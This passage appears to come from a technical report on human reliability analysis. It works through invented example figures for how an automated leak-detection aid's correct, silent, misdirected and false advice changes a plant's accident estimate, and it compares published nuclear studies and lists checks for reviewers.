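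A first failure can happen only once per operator, so a study of first failures needs many people. If 12 of 30 operators miss the leak, the estimate of p_O is 0.40, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.59. Testing 30 operators in each of the five groups would require 150 people, which may be more than one plant employs. Researchers could test each operator several times instead, but would have to report the first failure separately from the later ones. Even a large study could not recreate two years of correct alerts in a few days, so its estimate of p_O might still be too low.

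## How the boundaries change the risk estimate

The example plant has 2 leaks a year. The aid alerts correctly in 95% of them, is silent in 4% and gives misdirected advice in 1%. It also gives false advice once a year. All these numbers are invented, and this aid is more reliable than the one in the earlier examples.

Operators fail to isolate 1% of leaks after a correct alert, 30% when the aid is silent and 50% after misdirected advice. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that operators who fail when the aid is silent always do nothing, and that those who fail after misdirected advice always follow it, so p_O is 0.30 and p_M is 0.50.

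Operators respond to false advice by closing section B 20% of the time. The shift supervisor then compares the isolation with the flow display and can have B reopened before the reactor overheats. This second check fails 10% of the time and has its own branch, so p_F covers only the closing of B and is 0.20.

An accident is either a leak that nobody isolates in time or a loss of cooling after false advice. Every accident does the same amount of harm, so the analyst can add the two kinds together.

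### The yearly total

| Situation | Times a year | Operator fails | Second check fails | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak, correct alert | 2 × 0.95 = 1.90 | 0.01 | – | 0.019 |
| Leak, silent aid | 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 | 0.30 | – | 0.024 |
| Leak, misdirected advice | 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 | 0.50 | – | 0.010 |
| No leak, false advice | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Total | | | | 0.073 |

The total of 0.073 accidents a year is about one every 14 years. Without the aid, operators would miss 5% of leaks, which gives 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 accidents a year, or one every ten years. The aid cuts leak accidents from 0.10 to 0.053 a year but causes 0.020 cooling accidents a year, a net reduction of 0.027. These figures exclude known outages and apply only if operators never isolate a healthy section without advice.

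The aid fails in only 5% of leaks, but those leaks produce 64% of the leak accidents. False advice produces 27% of all accidents.

### Changing one boundary at a time

An event's boundaries are what it includes and what its probability is conditioned on. To find out how much each boundary affects the risk estimate, the analyst has to change only that boundary. Published comparisons don't always do this. For example, Wen's results for the gas-liquid separator differ in their failure rates as well as their structure.

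In the next table, each row makes one change to the plant's model.

| Change | Affected term | New total | Compared with 0.073 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one pooled event for responses to leaks | False advice: 0.020 → 0 | 0.053 | 27% lower |
| Use the manual miss probability for a silent aid | Silent: 0.024 → 0.004 | 0.053 | 27% lower |
| Leave out the probability that the aid is silent | Silent: 0.024 → 0.60 | 0.649 | 8.9 times as high |
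| Count only excess errors with a silent aid | Silent: 0.024 → 0.020 | 0.069 | 5% lower |
| Count misdirected advice under both events | Misdirected: 0.010 → 0.020 | 0.083 | 14% higher |
| Leave out the second check | False advice: 0.020 → 0.20 | 0.253 | 3.5 times as high |
| Count the second check twice | False advice: 0.020 → 0.002 | 0.055 | 25% lower |
| Leave out failures after correct alerts | Correct: 0.019 → 0 | 0.054 | 26% lower |

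The pooled event might be called "operator does not isolate the leak". Its probability, 0.053 / 2 = 0.0265 per leak, is correct. But it covers only leaks, so better data on responses to leaks would not reveal the missing 0.020.

Using the manual miss probability for a silent aid assumes that operators watch the pressure display as closely as they did before the plant installed the aid. An analyst may be tempted to use it because the plant may have years of records from that period. The omission term then becomes 2 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.004, a sixth of its correct value. The total happens to match the one from the pooled event, but the uncounted accidents are oil leaks instead of losses of cooling. A plant manager using this model would see little reason to pay for a clearer pressure display.

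If the probability that the aid is silent is left out, the omission term becomes 2 × 0.30 = 0.60, which is 25 times too high. This is equivalent to assuming that the aid misses every leak. Someone would probably notice the error, because the plant would appear to have more than six times as many accidents as it would without an aid.

Counting only the excess error means using 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 for p_O. This leaves only 0.004 accidents a year out of the estimate because the manual miss probability is so low. The example uses 0.05 for all leaks, including those the aid misses. If those leaks were also hard for people to detect, with a manual miss probability of 0.20, counting only the excess error would leave out 0.016 accidents a year.

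The false-advice term is multiplied by the second check's failure probability, so leaving the check out raises the term tenfold, and counting it twice cuts the term tenfold.

Anyone who models only automation bias risks leaving out the last row, which covers operator failures after a correct alert. Operators rarely fail this way, but correct alerts are so common that these failures cause about a quarter of the accidents.

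Errors can also partly cancel each other. If a model counts misdirected advice under both events and also counts the second check twice, the total is 0.065, only 11% below the correct one. A reviewer who compared this total with the plant's accident history would probably find nothing wrong.

Most of these errors would not change the decision to install the aid, because the total stays below the 0.10 expected without it. The plant would reject a useful aid only if the estimate left out the second check or the probability of silence. Errors of this kind would more easily change the choice between two aids.

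### A decision reversed

Suppose the manufacturer offers a more sensitive version of the aid. It is silent in 2% of leaks instead of 4% and correct in 97% instead of 95%, but it gives false advice three times a year instead of once.

Designers often have to choose between fewer missed cases and fewer false alarms. Strigini and colleagues note that in pattern detection, people and algorithms can often miss far fewer cases if they accept more false alarms, though too many may make an aid useless.

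| Accidents a year | Standard aid | Sensitive aid |
|---|---|---|
| Leak, correct alert | 0.0190 | 0.0194 |
| Leak, silent aid | 0.0240 | 0.0120 |
| Leak, misdirected advice | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| **All leaks (pooled estimate)** | **0.0530** | **0.0414** |
| No leak, false advice | 0.0200 | 0.0600 |
| **Full estimate** | **0.0730** | **0.1014** |

The pooled estimate falls from 0.053 to 0.041, so the sensitive aid appears to prevent about a fifth of accidents. In the full estimate, accidents rise by 39%, from 0.073 to 0.101. The plant would do very slightly better with no aid.

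Counting the second check twice also reverses the decision, because the totals become 0.055 for the standard aid and 0.047 for the sensitive one. In this case the model does include an event for false advice, so a reviewer who checked only that the event was present would miss the double counting.

The sensitive aid prevents 0.0116 leak accidents a year, and each false alert adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 cooling accidents. The sensitive aid is therefore the better choice only if it gives fewer than about 1.6 false alerts a year. The result also depends on treating all accidents as equally harmful. If a loss of cooling after false advice did less than about 29% as much harm as an unstopped leak, the sensitive aid would be the better choice.

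### If operators respond differently

The comparison changes only the aid and holds the operator's probabilities fixed. Real operators might respond differently to the sensitive aid, and they are much more likely to notice its false alerts than its better detection.

With the standard aid, a silent leak happens about once every 12 years, and with the sensitive aid about once every 25. Hardly anyone would work at the plant long enough to notice the difference. Strigini and colleagues make the same point about screening, where cancers are so rare that readers may not see enough of the software's misses to notice an improvement. But within a year or two of switching to the sensitive aid, operators would notice that false alerts had risen from about a third of all alerts to about 60%.

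It is hard to predict how a person will respond to repeated problems with an automated system's output. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) considers a person working with an automated system to fit an extra aircraft into a landing sequence. After repeated problems, the person might ignore the system altogether or keep using its results without understanding them.

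If the plant's operators became more sceptical and followed only 10% of false advice, the sensitive aid would cause 0.071 accidents a year, just below the standard aid's 0.073. But the same scepticism could lead them to dismiss real alerts. If they failed after 2% of correct alerts instead of 1%, the total would rise to 0.091. The increase is this large because the plant has almost two correct alerts a year.

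A calculation with fixed probabilities is a reasonable starting point, but it shouldn't be the only basis for a plant's choice between two aids. Analysts could repeat it for sceptical and for trusting operators, as long as they change the responses to both true and false alerts each time.

### Which uncertain input matters more

The least certain inputs are p_O and p_F, so both need a plausible range.

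The values of *a* (the degree of dependence) from the mammography and flying studies range from 20% to 54%. With a manual miss probability of 0.05, these values put p_O between 0.24 and 0.56.

Nuclear analyses of harmful actions offer a rough guide to p_F. In the ATHEANA examples that Reer tabulates, analysts put the probability of the wrong action between 0.1 and 0.5, given a situation that makes it look right. These are expert judgements, and most of the situations involve failed gauges or misleading readings rather than advice from an aid.

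The table gives the total number of accidents a year with the standard aid.

| | p_F = 0.10 | p_F = 0.20 | p_F = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **p_O = 0.24** | 0.058 | 0.068 | 0.098 |
| **p_O = 0.30** | 0.063 | 0.073 | 0.103 |
| **p_O = 0.56** | 0.084 | 0.094 | 0.124 |

With the other input at its original value, varying p_O across its range changes the total by 0.026, and varying p_F across its range changes it by 0.040. So p_F matters more, partly because its range is wider. Of the two, only p_F can by itself make the aid worse than no aid, which happens once it exceeds 0.47. Skitka's students followed 65% of wrong directives, and setting p_F to 0.65 would bring the total to 0.118.

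The choice between the two aids depends even more on p_F. The sensitive aid is better only if

p_O > 5 × p_F + 0.01.

With p_F at 0.20, the sensitive aid would be the better choice only if p_O were above 1, which is impossible, so no study of missed leaks could justify buying it. With p_F at 0.10, the sensitive aid is the better choice if p_O is above 0.51, which is near the top of its range. If the plant can afford only one simulator study before choosing, it should study responses to false advice.

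These results rely on the second check. In the analyses that Reer reviews, the probability that recovery fails is mostly between 0.04 and 0.2, which gives totals from 0.061 to 0.093 with the standard aid. But a supervisor who hears the operator's explanation first may accept it. If the 10% failure probability came from supervisors who judged the situation independently, THERP's formula for high dependence would raise it to 55% and the total to 0.163. The plant would then be better off without the aid, even though p_O and p_F had not changed.

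### Published comparisons

Some nuclear studies have moved a boundary and reported how the result changed. They concern conventional automation, not AI advisers, but the errors are similar.

The closest parallel to using the manual miss probability when an aid is silent comes from a South Korean study, *Condition-based Human Reliability Assessment for Digitalized Control Room* (Kang, Eom and colleagues, 2005). It examined plants where one digital system both starts the safety equipment and raises the operators' alarms. If that system fails, operators have to start the equipment themselves, without the alarms that would normally prompt them. Existing risk models nevertheless used a human error probability that assumed normal alarms and readings.

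Kang and colleagues replaced that single probability with separate ones for different conditions. They assumed operators would have 30% of the normal diagnosis time left if they lost the alarms, and 10% if they also lost the readings. The probability that neither the system nor the operator would start the backup feedwater rose about 49-fold, from 0.0000257 to 0.00125. The probability that neither would shut down the reactor after a small coolant leak rose about 89-fold, from 0.0000000251 to 0.00000223.

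The size of these increases depends on the assumed diagnosis times. In a later journal paper, *Application of condition-based HRA method for a manual actuation*, Kang and Jang (2006) acknowledge that the error probability for each condition is simply an assumption.

The study also shows that a single probability can be enough when nearly all the failures happen under one condition. This was true of the reactor shutdown, where a single probability based on lost alarms gave 0.00000222, almost exactly the detailed result. For the feedwater, no single probability worked. One for lost alarms gave 0.00094, which was too low, and one for lost alarms and readings gave 0.0031, which was too high.

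Using separate probabilities also changed the ranking of causes. The shared failure of the water-level sensors moved from second to first, above the failure of an output module, because it leaves the operator with neither alarms nor readings. An engineer using the older model, with its single probability, might have wrongly improved the output module first.

A large error in one part of a model may hardly change the overall risk estimate. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues raised the human error probabilities for four safety signals by factors of 17 to 45. The plant's core damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents a year that damage the reactor core, rose by only 3%. Raising the same probabilities by factors of 40 to 96 increased it by 7%. Most of the plant's risk evidently came from other causes. In the leak example, the omission event makes up a third of the total,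 so the same kind of error changes the estimate more.

Kim, Jung and Son (2005), in *The MDTA-based Method for Assessing Diagnosis Failures and Their Risk Impacts*, tested the effect of adding an event that the usual model leaves out. After a small coolant leak, operators might mistake it for a different problem and stop the pumps that inject cooling water. The calculation has the same form as the one for false advice:

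probability of the event = probability of misdiagnosis × probability of the unsafe action × probability that recovery fails.

The most likely misdiagnosis had a probability of 0.00644. With about 0.003 small leaks a year and a 2% chance that operators would stop the injection and fail to restart it, this path added 0.003 × 0.00644 × 0.02 = 0.00000039 core damage accidents a year. Together, the added events raised the core damage frequency from small leaks by 26.5% and the plant's total by 5.4%.

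According to Reer, the 2% assumes that operators always take the unsafe action once they have misdiagnosed the leak, and then multiplies a 20% chance that procedures fail to correct the error by a 10% chance that an independent adviser fails to. A Swiss study of similar errors gave no extra credit for having both. If Kim, Jung and Son had counted only the adviser, the added risk would be about five times as high, and the core damage frequency from small leaks would more than double instead of rising by about a quarter. Reer thinks the Swiss rule may be too cautious when operators have more than half an hour and several procedures. The two recoveries may well be partly independent, but the result depends heavily on how independent they are.

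Reer also compares two estimates for operators who wrongly stop an emergency method of cooling the core. A British analysis that did not explicitly model misleading water-level readings gave 0.02. A Japanese analysis covered only cases where a water-level gauge had failed, and gave 0.0879 × 0.5 = 0.044 before recovery. The plants and methods differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, misleading readings could evidently matter as much as everything the British analysis modelled.

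The opposite mistake is to model only the misleading situation. In another ATHEANA example, analysts gave a probability of one in ten million to the combination of several failed gauges, operators worried about overcooling, and those operators cutting off cooling water. Reer objects that the analysis implies a negligible chance of error in all other circumstances, although operators at real plants have reduced cooling when the gauges were working. Omitting those errors is like omitting failures after correct alerts in the leak example.

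None of these studies shows how much commission and omission events would each contribute to risk at a plant with an AI aid. *A pilot study for errors of commission for a boiling water reactor* (Podofillini, Dang and colleagues, 2013) does suggest that harmful actions are worth modelling. It found that the most important errors of commission at a Swiss plant contributed about as much risk as the most important errors of omission. The study used both terms in the reliability analysts' sense, and estimated the probabilities from expert judgement and interviews with plant staff.

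### Checks for a reviewer

A risk model can meet its formal requirements and still leave out harmful actions. In *Errors of Commission in HRA*, He, Andersson and colleagues (2018) found no specific requirement on errors of commission in the main US standard for risk assessment or in the Swedish and Finnish rules. Under the stricter British guidance, reviewers were to confirm that analysts had searched systematically for misdiagnoses and modelled the credible ones correctly.

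In a 2017 survey, 4 of 17 nuclear organisations said they explicitly modelled errors of commission after an initiating event, including the consequences. Another 7 included such errors in their probabilities, but it was unclear whether they modelled the consequences. The other 6 left them out.

A reviewer can find most of the errors in the leak example by changing an input and seeing whether the result makes sense:

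1. **Set the number of leaks to zero.** The model should still give 0.020 accidents a year from false advice. If it gives none, the commission event in a healthy plant is missing.
2. **Set the probability of a silent aid to zero**, and raise the probability of a correct alert to match. The omission term should disappear. If it doesn't, the model has left out the aid's failure probability.
3. **Trace p_O to its source.** It should come from people who believed an aid was working when it missed something. A rate from before the plant had an aid is a manual miss probability.
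4. **Look for a separate manual-miss event.** If the model has one, p_O should be the excess. If not, p_O should be the total.
5. **Add up the probabilities at each split.** The aid's states should add up to 1, and so should the operator's responses to each state. If misdirected advice counts under both events, its responses add up to 1.5, because the 0.50 appears twice alongside the 0.50 for success.
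6. **Set the second check to always fail.** The false-advice term should rise from 0.020 to 0.20. Then find out whether the source of the 0.20 recorded the operator's first action or the final position of the valve. If it recorded the final position, the model may count the check twice.
7. **Ask what the second checker looks at.** A supervisor who reads only the aid's screen, or hears only the operator's account, needs a higher failure probability than one who checks the flow display first.
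8. **Compare aids on everything that changes.** A claim that a new aid misses fewer leaks should come with its rate of false advice, and with a second calculation in which operators trust it more or less than the old one.
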